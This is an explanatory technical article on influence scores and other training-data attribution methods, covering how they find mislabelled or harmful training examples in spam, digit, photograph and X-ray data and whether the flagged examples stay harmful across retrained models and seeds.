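# Finding mislabelled and harmful training examples with influence scores, and whether the findings hold for other models

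## What influence scores measure and what it means for a bad example to harm other models

Training-data attribution methods score each example in a machine-learning training set by its effect on the trained model. For example, a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. An attribution method estimates, for each email, how the filter would have differed without it. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s studied how far a single observation can shift a fitted line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made it a practical tool for modern machine learning.

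People use influence scores to explain a prediction by identifying the training examples behind it, or to clean the data by finding examples that are mislabelled or make the model worse, then fixing or deleting them. Unlike explanation, cleaning involves training another model on the data that remains after the flagged examples are deleted, so the flags must be correct for a model that did not exist when the scores were computed. K and Søgaard (2021) made this requirement explicit in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*.

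### Loss, gradient, Hessian and retraining

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the n training examples small.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on example z rises as that parameter increases. Training usually computes the gradient on a few examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, but they are not zero themselves, so a step on one example alone would still move the parameters.

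The Hessian H is a table of how those slopes change as the parameters move, which describes the curvature of the average loss. The lower the curvature in a given direction, the further a small change to the training data moves the parameters in that direction.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model, and see how much the loss changes on some chosen example z'. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for all n training examples takes n further training runs, which is feasible only for a small classifier.

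### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from one trained model, without retraining. The derivation treats removal as a change of weight. In the average loss every example has weight 1/n. Give one example z an extra weight ε, and the minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. At the new minimum the slopes must cancel again. Writing R for the average loss,

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

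For a small shift, the first term is roughly HΔ, because ∇R(θ̂) was zero and the Hessian gives the rate at which slopes change. The second term is roughly ε ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Setting ε = −1/n cancels the example's weight entirely, which is the same as removing it, so removal shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). To get from a shift in the parameters to a change in the loss on z', multiply by the slope of that loss:

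I(z, z') = ∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), and the loss on z' changes by about I(z, z') / n.

The ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers combine into a single number. That number, divided by n, is the influence score.

The score is positive if removing z would raise the loss on z', which means z helps, and negative if removing z would lower the loss, which means z harms. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, read the signs the same way, and K and Søgaard define the formula with this sign. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because their formula describes adding weight to an example, so harmful examples have positive scores in their notation. Scores below follow the removal convention, whichever convention the original paper used.

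Influence differs from similarity between examples because it includes the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. An example has the most influence when it pushes the model's parameters in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

The derivation requires a true minimum and an invertible Hessian, and large neural networks usually have neither. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. The formula then estimates how a model would respond if it stayed near its trained parameters, which is narrower than the effect of full retraining. Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the effects of actually removing examples. On handwritten digits, the two matched closely for a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier). For a small convolutional network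 that had not converged, their correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. Koh and Liang continued training that network from its existing parameters instead of starting afresh, so they did not test the effect of changing the random starting point.

Self-influence is the special case where z' = z, and it needs no test data. It estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the example were missing from training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains it as a measure of whether an example is "one of its kind". Self-influence is small when many similar examples remain to keep the loss low, and large when nothing else in the data would have led the model to the example's label. Mislabelled examples tend to have large self-influence, so people search for them at the top of a self-influence ranking.

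With positive curvature, self-influence is zero or positive for every example, so its sign cannot separate harmful examples from helpful ones. A high value marks an example as unusual but does not show whether it harms anything else.

### Scores that avoid the Hessian, or approximate it

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which follows training as it happened. In the idealised version, each training step uses one example, and TracIn credits that example with whatever the step did to the loss on z'. Over the whole training set these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z'. Since nobody can store every step of a long run, the practical version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, or checkpoints:

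TracIn(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z', θᵢ),

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size around it. No Hessian appears. With a single checkpoint and no step size, what remains is plain gradient similarity: the dot product of two gradients (Grad-Dot), or, after dividing by their lengths, the cosine between them (Grad-Cos).

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn's score is better than the leave-one-out effect when a data set contains copies. Deleting one of two identical examples changes almost nothing, although the pair may matter a good deal. TracIn counts each copy's effect every time training uses it. However, it doesn't measure what would happen if an example were deleted, which is what a data cleaner wants to know.

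Methods that keep the curvature need an approximation to the Hessian that takes less computation, because the Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used one called EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC approximates a damped version of the Hessian with no negative curvature (the Gauss-Newton Hessian) by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. It then re-estimates the amount of curvature along each direction those matrices supply, so that inverting the approximation comes down to dividing by a list of numbers.

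### Four numbers, a mean and a median

As an illustration, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. It predicts θ for every example, with loss ½(x − θ)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ = 4. The gradient on an example x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1.

At θ = 4, the example 10 has gradient −6. The formula predicts that removing it shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5, but retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The predicted shift is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, and removing the example removes a quarter of that curvature. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct for this by dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h, where h is (for simple linear models) the example's share of the curvature. Here h = ¼, so −1.5 becomes −2, which matches retraining. They found that the uncorrected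 formula's predictions were too small on image, text and audio classifiers with many parameters relative to the number of examples, and also when they deliberately added a mislabelled image to the training set.

For a test point at 2, the gradient is 2, so the influence score of the training point 10 is 2 × (−6) / 4 = −3, a predicted fall of 3 in the test loss. But that loss is only 2, and retraining brings it to zero. This time the formula overestimates the fall, because it extends the slope at θ = 4 in a straight line while the real loss curve flattens out. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the curvature of the test loss, which changes the predicted fall in this example from 3 to 1.875.

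The self-influence of 10 is (−6)² / 4 = 9. The true rise in its own loss is from 18 to 32, or 14.

| Example removed | Mean: predicted change in loss at 2 | Mean: true change | Median: true change | Self-influence (mean) | True change in own loss (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.375 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 | +0.375 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.72 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
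| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −0.125 | 9.0 | 14.0 |

For the mean, the formula gives the right sign but the wrong size for every score, and the example a person would pick stands out in both rankings. But whether an example is harmful depends on the test point. If the test point were 10, the same training example would score +9 and be the most helpful of the four.

Whether an example counts as harmful also depends on the method. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and TracIn uses two checkpoints, the start and the end, with equal step sizes. At the start, the training example at 10 and the test point at 2 both pull θ upwards, and the product of their gradients is +20. At the end they pull in opposite directions, and the product is −12. The total is positive, so TracIn counts 10 as helpful. This describes the course of training fairly, since 10 sped θ towards 2 before pulling it past, but it is a poor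 guide to whether to delete 10.

The median column shows a second learner, which predicts the median of its data. The median is 2.5 with all four numbers and 2 without 10, so removing 10 reduces the squared loss on the test point at 2 from 0.125 to zero. This is one sixteenth as much as the removal helps the learner that predicts the mean. If 1,000 replaces 10, the mean rises to 251.5 but the median is still 2.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd make the general point that a single outlier can move a least-squares fit by any amount, whereas a fit that minimises the median squared error withstands bad values in up to half the data.

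The row for 3 is more awkward because 3 is an ordinary number that helps the mean, yet here it harms the median exactly as much as 10 does.

Real classifiers can differ in the same way. Koh and Liang scored the same dog and fish photographs with two models, one that compares raw pixels and one that uses features from Inception, a large image network. For a test picture of a fish, dogs that looked similar to it were mostly harmful to the pixel model, but some of the most helpful training images for the Inception model were dogs.

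### Mislabelled, harmful, rare and hard

The 10 might be a typing error for 1 or a correct reading of something unusual. Its influence score is the same either way, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether an example is wrong.

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, call an example mislabelled if its recorded label has a probability below some threshold under the true process that links inputs to labels. This definition doesn't involve a trained model, so being mislabelled is a property of the data. But the threshold is a choice. If an input belongs to one class 99% of the time and to another 1% of the time, the second label may be an error, or it may be correct but rare.

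Whether a training example is harmful depends on the model and on how its performance is measured, so even a correctly labelled example can be harmful. Koh and Liang show a correctly labelled training image of a 7 that makes their digit classifier less confident about a test image of another 7, because the two images are very different to the model.

Rare examples belong to groups with only a handful of members in the data set. Most scores rate them much like errors, since little else in the data supports their labels, and George and colleagues note that nobody can tell the two apart from a few scattered points alone. The confusion matters because the best classifiers get their last few percent of accuracy from rare examples. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a partial solution. They trained a network on half the data, continued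 training on the other half, and recorded when it began to misclassify each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 10% of labels flipped, this measure would rank a random flipped example as more suspect than a random correct one 94% of the time. For measures taken from the first round of training alone, the figure was between 58% and 90%.

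Hard examples are learnable, but only with more data or a more capable model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied them in preference data, where a language model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Four models did better when training left out the pairs with the highest loss on held-out data. To test whether those pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and the drop in performance remained. This is evidence against most of them being mislabelled, though some could have been, since flipping every label also spoils the correct ones. The best share of data to keep, counting from the easiest, was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. The exact percentages come from a curve fitted to scattered results, but they indicate that some examples were worth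 keeping for the large model even though the small model did better without them, with the same labels in both cases.

### The transfer requirement

K and Søgaard hold that examples flagged as mislabelled should harm the model that produced the scores and be "likely to be harmful to other models, as well". This property is called transfer.

Their sentence joins two properties, being mislabelled and being harmful, that don't always occur together. A flipped label is wrong whichever model is trained on it, but its harm has to be shown for each model. The wrong label does give a reason to expect harm in other models, because any model that tries to fit it is pulled towards a wrong answer. That pull may be as slight as the effect of 10 on the median. Correctly labelled examples don't give even this reason to expect harm in other models.

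K and Søgaard ask for the same robustness when the scores are used as explanations. That demand seems too strong, because an explanation of why one filter misclassified one email can be true of that filter and no other. A rule for deleting data does need this robustness.

How strict the requirement is depends on what changes between the scored model and the new one. The smallest change is to the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Retraining after cleaning always involves some change of this kind, because deleting examples alters the sequence of training steps. If the flagged examples do no harm under a new seed, the method has only detected chance effects of a single run.

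A larger change is to use a new architecture or model size while keeping the training data otherwise the same. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) used scores from an 18-layer image network to choose which classes to drop when training a 50-layer one, and the scores carried over relatively well. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that scores fitted to one architecture still predicted the effect of deletions on another, though less accurately.

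The largest change is a new model family with its own pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text before being fine-tuned on a smaller set. Models from different families start fine-tuning with different knowledge. If an example repeats what one model already predicts confidently, its gradient is near zero and it hardly changes that model, but it may teach another model something new, whether helpful or harmful.

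Each larger change includes the smaller ones, since a different architecture also starts from different random parameters. So if scores differ between two seeds, a difference between two architectures is hard to interpret until someone averages the scores over several runs.

### Score agreement and the retraining test

Researchers check transfer in two ways. The one that takes less compute is score agreement, which means computing scores with two models and comparing the rankings. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Top-10% overlap is the share of one ranking's highest-scored tenth that also appears in the other's, and it would be about 10% by chance.

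The retraining test is stronger. One model flags the examples, a second model trains without them, and a comparison model trains without the same number of randomly chosen examples. The comparison is needed because shrinking the training set can affect a model regardless of which examples are removed. *CS-Shapley* (2022) scores examples with a "source" classifier, using Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over many possible training sets. It then removes examples in order of score while retraining a different "target" classifier. The values generally carried over to the target, including from simple classifiers to neural networks.

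High agreement between models does not guarantee that harm transfers. Scoring every text by its length, for example, would give perfect agreement without measuring harm. Ranking real influence scores also discards the zero point, which separates helpful examples from harmful ones. Two models can therefore rank the same examples last even if those examples harm one model and are only the least useful for the other. Gao and colleagues found something close to this in preference data. Their language models learned examples in much the same order, from easy to hard, but the point at which further examples stopped helping varied with model size. K and Søgaard found that the most stable scores in their comparison were the worst at detecting deliberately planted examples.

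Training examples that influence scores flag as harmful for one model can also harm another model, even if the scores for that model flag different examples. For instance, if 2,000 of 10,000 training examples have flipped labels, the tenth ranked most harmful for one model could consist of 1,000 flipped examples, and the tenth ranked most harmful for another could consist of the other 1,000. The two sets would share no examples, which is less overlap than expected by chance, yet deleting either set could help both models.

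Scores can also disagree with retraining tests because they usually describe the deletion of one example, while a retraining test deletes a group. If the model predicts the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10, its loss at 2 is 0.125. Removing either 3 or 10 lowers that loss to zero, but removing both moves the median to 1.5 and returns the loss to 0.125. K and Søgaard describe the opposite case, in which two neighbouring points each seem irrelevant because the other holds the decision boundary in place, but deleting both moves it completely. Adding up individual scores misses both effects. Heo and colleagues built a correction from pairs of examples, and on six combinations of data set and model it tracked the results of real group deletions substantially better than the plain sum. Most scores used for filtering have no such correction, so a retraining test may fail because of the summing rather than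 because the individual flags were wrong.

Random differences between training runs also add noise to the retraining test. To average out this noise, *Datamodels* trained up to 20 models for each deletion it checked.

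## Finding deliberately flipped labels in spam, digit and X-ray data

Researchers can measure how well influence scores find wrong labels only if they know which labels are wrong. They usually take a data set with mostly correct labels, change some on purpose, train a model on the result and count how many of the changed labels they can find using the scores. Koh and Liang ran an early and much copied version of this test on Enron1, a public collection of emails marked as spam or legitimate.

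Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 4,147 emails, representing each by the words it contained, regardless of order. Before training, they flipped the labels of a random 10%, or about 415 emails. They then simulated a person who checks emails one at a time and corrects any flipped labels. The person checked the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss (highest first), or at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different emails flipped.

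Self-influence found a larger share of the flipped labels than training loss or random order did, and it led to a more accurate corrected classifier on 1,035 test emails. The comparison with training loss matters more, because any sensible score should beat random order and the loss takes almost no computation.

### What leverage adds to the loss

For logistic regression, the self-influence formula is simple enough to take apart. Let x list the words in an email, let y be its recorded label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), and let p be the model's probability that it is spam. The gradient of the loss is (p − y)x, so the influence of the email on itself is

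I(z, z) = (p − y)² xᵀH⁻¹x.

The first factor is the squared residual, which measures how far the prediction is from the recorded label. The second factor, which statisticians call leverage, is large when an email contains words that few other emails share.

The loss equals −log(1 − |p − y|), which rises with the size of the residual, so sorting emails by loss gives the same order as sorting them by squared residual. Any advantage of self-influence over the loss in the spam experiment therefore comes from leverage.

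Leverage can help because a classifier can partly fit a wrong label by adjusting the weights on rare words. The residual then shrinks, and the loss no longer gives the email away. Four invented emails show the benefit and the cost:

| Email | Residual | Leverage | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, common words | 0.9 | 2 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Correct, common words | 0.6 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
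| Flipped, rare words | 0.5 | 20 | 0.69 | 5.00 |
| Correct, rare words | 0.3 | 20 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

Ranking by loss wrongly puts a correct email with common words ahead of the flipped email with rare words, while ranking by self-influence wrongly puts a correct email with rare words ahead of the flipped email with common words. Which mistake is more common depends on the data, and on Enron, leverage helped more than it hurt.

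Koh and Liang also tested what each term in the influence formula contributes, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Leaving out the training image's residual made many unimportant images look influential. Leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 look helpful for a test image of a 7, although many were harmful.

### Networks that have learned the wrong labels

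Results on neural networks are much less consistent. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) corrupted labels in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence included over 80% of the wrong labels. They calculated self-influence with a slower method that re-optimises the network for each image, but report that influence functions agree closely with it.

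Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) got a very different result on CIFAR-10 photographs in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. With ordinary influence functions, they had to inspect 75% of the images to find about 80% of the wrong labels, barely better than checking in random order.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, had both outcomes in one paper. They caught almost 90% of the flipped labels in MNIST while flagging only 0.40% of the correct ones, but saw much weaker separation on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The set-ups differ in nearly every respect:

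| Test | Training data | Model | Wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 4,147 emails | Logistic regression | Random 10% | Self-influence |
| Bae and colleagues | About 6,000 digits | Network with two hidden layers | Random 10% | Self-influence |
| Ko and colleagues | 2,000 photographs | ResNet-18 | Random 20% | Self-influence |
| Jørgensen and colleagues, digits | About 11,800 4s and 9s | Network with three convolutional layers | 20% of 9s, all changed to 4 | Mean influence on test errors |
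| Jørgensen and colleagues, X-rays | Chest X-rays | ResNet-18, pretrained | 20% of positives, all changed to negative | Mean influence on test errors |

One likely cause of the failure on photographs is that the network had memorised its labels. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and Ko and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on only 2,000 images. A network that fits every label, right or wrong, has residuals near zero, so self-influence has little to measure. Ko and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that self-influence depends on the size of an example's gradient and mislabelled images can end up with smaller gradients than correctly labelled ones.

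In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) observed the opposite, that mislabelled examples tended to have larger gradients than correct ones. Cosine similarity, which ignores the size of gradients, was worse at finding errors than their other class-based scores when they flagged 15% or more of a text data set. Both observations could hold if the networks differed in how completely they had fitted the wrong labels, but neither paper tests this.

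Memorisation is probably not the full explanation, because the digit network of Bae and colleagues was also large for its data. The images matter too. Handwritten 3s look alike, so a wrong label on one conflicts with the labels on the others. Ko and colleagues had only about 200 photographs per class, so many of the correctly labelled ones may have been rare examples, which are easy to confuse with errors.

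The approximation of the inverse Hessian may also have failed. In a separate experiment, Ko and colleagues added copies of test images to the CIFAR-10 training data and tested whether influence functions ranked each copy first. The copy ranked first for 30% of test images when the approximation ran for 100 steps, for 45% with 1,000 steps, and for none with 10,000. More steps should bring the estimate closer to the true inverse, so the calculation was evidently diverging. This makes it hard to tell how much of the poor result on mislabelled photographs is due to self-influence itself.

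Ko and colleagues propose a score that avoids the Hessian. They briefly update the trained network to raise its loss, then flag the images whose loss has changed most. This fits the finding by Maini and colleagues that networks forget mislabelled examples quickly. Ko and colleagues report that the score found over 80% of the wrong labels within the first 300 images checked. However, they assigned random classes to 400 images, and 300 is only 75% of 400. The reported figure is therefore possible only if some of the random labels happened to be correct, and even then nearly all of the first 300 images would have to be mislabelled.

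Other tests on small images show smaller differences between methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared several attribution methods on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of labels flipped, and reports similar accuracy for all of them. *f-INE* (2025) reports that with 20% of MNIST labels wrong, its own score and TracIn performed almost equally well, while influence functions found about 4% fewer of the errors on average.

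### Flips that all go the same way

Jørgensen and colleagues studied systematic labelling errors, such as those that arise when doctors often miss a disease. They relabelled about 1,190 images of 9s as 4s. Because these wrong labels are consistent with one another, they should have lower self-influence. But the flipped images also push the network towards misreading test 9s as 4s, so they looked for these images by averaging each training image's influence over the misclassified test images. The chosen threshold flagged about 1,070 flipped images and only about 40 correctly labelled ones. Unlike self-influence, this method needs test images with reliable labels.

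The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Scans with flipped labels again had higher scores on average, but many correctly labelled scans also scored highly. For one misclassified test scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this significant because only 20% of labels were wrong, but at that rate ten random scans would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time. The true rate was lower because they flipped 20% of the positive scans and none of the negative ones. If half the scans were positive, the chance would be about 7%, so the result from this single test scan would still be weak evidence.

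They suggest two reasons for the drop. The network may not have learned the complex structure of the X-rays well, and they computed the Hessian for its last layer only. The second reason can't explain the whole drop, because the digit experiment also used a crude approximation, which kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. Any X-rays that were already mislabelled in the original data would also count as false alarms if the score flagged them.

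### Labels that people got wrong

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N provide a more realistic test because they pair the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators, including the annotators' mistakes. Researchers can compare these labels with the original ones. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 34-layer network on these datasets and estimated each training image's influence on a set of correctly labelled validation images. They measured how often a random mislabelled image ranked as more suspect than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 50%.

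| Method | CIFAR-10N, three sets of labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence functions | 60–66% | 57% |
| TracIn | 54–66% | 56% |
| EK-FAC | 57–72% | 60% |
| New method | 96–97% | 91% |

The older methods failed for much the same reason as they did on the 2,000 photographs. Ye and colleagues tracked detection through training and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy on the validation images, and was poor once the network had converged on the noisy labels. Stopping at the best checkpoint raised EK-FAC's detection to between 63% and 82%, but choosing that checkpoint requires knowing which labels are wrong.

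Their new method first trains the network further on the clean validation images, steering it towards parameters where small changes barely affect the validation loss. This should make the network fit the wrong labels less closely, so their residuals can grow again. The method then scores each training image with a formula similar to self-influence, using the Hessian computed on the validation data.

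A further experiment supports this reading. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the standard formula scored only 42% on the retuned network, worse than guessing. The validation gradients are small there, so multiplying by them leaves little signal. Replacing that product with a term that squares the effect of the training image's own gradient raised the figure to 96%. The main comparison is between influence methods, so it doesn't show whether the plain loss on the retuned network would do as well.

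The method also needs clean labels. Ye and colleagues used 10,000 validation images by default, but when they used only 1,000, the score on the noisiest version fell just from 96.5% to 93.7%.

Self-influence can find real errors without a clean set when the data is simple. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the unaltered MNIST training images by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including several 3s that look more like 8s. They don't say how many of the 16 were mislabelled rather than just ambiguous, and we can't tell from the top 20 how many errors the ranking missed.

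### Confident learning and area under the margin

Some methods find wrong labels without estimating influence. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two of the best known. One of them, confident learning, splits the training data into several parts and trains a model with each part held out in turn. It uses the predictions on held-out examples to estimate how often examples of each true class carry each recorded label, then flags the examples whose labels are likely to be wrong.

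Confident learning and self-influence are closely related. Adding an example's self-influence to its training loss estimates the example's loss under a model trained without it. Confident learning gets predictions from such models directly, and it needs only a few extra training runs because each run leaves out many examples.

Area under the margin needs one training run. For each example, the margin is the network's score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class, and the method averages this margin over training. A network usually learns common patterns before it memorises exceptions, so a mislabelled example tends to have a low average even if the network eventually fits it perfectly.

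These methods also depend on the chosen model. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls the choice crucial, and reports better detection after adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often its predictions are right.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detectors on image and tabular data with artificial and real label errors. Each detector had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels. In most scenarios, the best detector combined a margin between class scores, as in area under the margin, with averaged predictions from models trained on the examples being checked. There was therefore usually no need to hold examples out of training.

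*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) makes the most direct comparison with an attribution method. It proposes a "label-swap audit" of the finished model. Some other scores, including confident learning and TracIn, came close to the audit or beat it in some settings. Plain loss was less accurate once the model had fitted the data. On a small image transformer, confident learning took about 23 minutes of GPU time for four extra models, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples.

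The comparison also depends on how errors are spread across classes. *SG-OIF* (2025) describes confident learning as particularly strong when they are spread evenly. When the spread was uneven, the label-swap audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning did in every run.

These results support the spam experiment's finding that training loss alone is a weak detector of wrong labels, at least once a model has fitted its data. They give much less support for computing an inverse Hessian for a deep network just to find wrong labels.

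### Random flips, human errors and a second model

Random flips are easier to find than most human errors. A photograph of a truck labelled "frog" looks like the other trucks in the data and unlike the frogs, so its label is inconsistent with theirs. People mislabel ambiguous examples and repeat the same mistakes, so their wrong labels are partly consistent with one another.

Pruthi and colleagues made their artificial errors more plausible by changing each label to the wrong class to which the model assigned the highest probability. Nguyen and colleagues studied data where each word has a label such as "person" or "organisation". They found that a person mislabelled as an organisation was harder to detect than the reverse, because many organisations have names that could belong to people, which makes the error more plausible.

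When Nguyen and colleagues flipped more labels, a larger share of the examples they flagged were mislabelled, partly because there were more errors to find. A detector can therefore look more precise in a test with 20% of labels wrong than it would be on a data set with 2%.

The weak results on CIFAR-10N may be partly due to the kind of mistakes people make, but Ko and colleagues had similar trouble with randomly flipped labels. Finding out whether the kind of mistake matters would take a test with the same network and the same number of errors, once with human mistakes and once with random ones. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) notes that ambiguous examples can also have high self-influence without being mislabelled.

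These tests also don't show whether the findings hold for other models. Koh and Liang measured test accuracy after their corrections, but with the same kind of classifier that produced the scores. Their classifier, logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, has a single best solution for a given data set, so the experiment couldn't show whether the findings hold across random seeds. They also corrected the labels instead of deleting the emails. A correction removes a harmful example and adds a useful one, so it can improve accuracy more than deletion would.

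*Influential Rank* (2021) comes closer to testing whether deletion helps. It reports that removing CIFAR-10 images by an influence-based score improved a trained network much more than removing those with the highest loss. But the network was the same one that had supplied the scores, trained further. The benchmark by George and colleagues, which involved training about 3 million models, uses one model to detect suspect examples and trains a separate model on the rest. It then measures the second model's test loss, so a detector scores well only if its deletions help that model.

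Before computing any scores, Jørgensen and colleagues trained several architectures on the digits with flipped labels and kept the one that showed the clearest damage. The same labels did less visible harm to the architectures they rejected, which is a small piece of evidence that the harm varies between models.

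## The same small network retrained from different seeds

A training example can harm one learner without harming a very different one, such as when one predicts the mean and the other predicts the median. K and Søgaard tested a much smaller change by training the same small convolutional network several times on the same images, from different seeds, and checking whether the same training images mattered in each run.

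The experiments used two easy tasks. One used 1,000 training images and 200 test images from MNIST, all of them 0s and 1s. The other used only the As and Bs from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, with about 800 for training and 200 for testing. The labels were the original ones, and the networks classified between 95% and 100% of images correctly.

K and Søgaard compared seven scores: the leave-one-out effect, influence functions, the idealised and checkpoint versions of TracIn, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and representer point selection. Representer point selection gives a training image a large score if the network fits that image poorly and represents it much like the test image in its last hidden layer. The network was small enough for them to invert the damped Hessian exactly, so errors in approximating the inverse can't explain the results for influence functions.

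In each comparison they changed only the starting weights, the order of the data, or the batch size (the number of examples per training step). For each test image, they compared the scores that two runs gave to all the training images. They then averaged the results over the test images and over the six pairs that four runs allow. On MNIST, they found:

| Score | New starting weights: rank correlation | New starting weights: top-10% overlap | New data order: rank correlation | New data order: top-10% overlap |
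|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.037 | 18.8% | 0.046 | 16.6% |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 26.1% | 0.066 | 32.8% |
| Idealised TracIn | 0.693 | 55.3% | 0.432 | 19.0% |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.830 | 55.8% | 0.954 | 78.6% |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 62.5% | 0.982 | 84.1% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.664 | 59.1% | 0.774 | 81.6% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.867 | 55.4% | 0.956 | 71.2% |

For the leave-one-out effect and influence functions, the ranking of training examples from one run barely predicts the ranking from another. Changing the batch size gave similar results. On CoMNIST, the top 10% of examples by leave-one-out effect overlapped by 11.6% across runs with different starting weights, barely above chance.

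Influence function scores have almost no rank correlation between runs, yet their top-10% overlap is well above chance. This could happen if an image's score keeps its size but changes its sign. With identical sizes and random signs, the correlation would be zero and the overlap about 50%. K and Søgaard don't report how often signs changed. Sign changes would be especially bad for data cleaning, because the same image could look very helpful in one run and very harmful in the next.

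The top-10% overlap in the table is more informative than the rank correlation, which can be high just because the scores separate the two classes. With two classes, gradient-based scores tend to be positive for training images of the same class as the test image and negative for the rest. If the scores did only this and ranked images at random within each class, the rank correlation between runs would be 0.75, but the top-10% overlap would be only 20%.

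### A standard that changes from run to run

The instability of the leave-one-out effect matters most because researchers judge other scores by how well they match this effect. If the effects measured in two runs are unrelated, a score that perfectly matches those in the first run will be unrelated to those in the second.

To estimate how much this limits any test, suppose each measured effect is the sum of a part common to all runs and independent noise. With new starting weights on MNIST, the linear correlation between runs' leave-one-out effects was 0.043, so the noise would have about 22 times the variance of the common part. Even a method that estimated the common part exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the effects measured in one run.

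In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) apply the same reasoning to larger models. They retrain on random subsets of the data and check how well attribution scores predict the results. For an image network on CIFAR-10, retraining noise produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For language models, the ratio was only 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. By their formula, a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of about 0.47 on CIFAR-10 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with the average of five. Two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

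These ratios are for leaving out many examples at once. Single examples have smaller effects, which take more runs to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 text sequences, each averaged over 50 seeds. For each seed, the models trained with and without a sequence had the same starting weights and data order.

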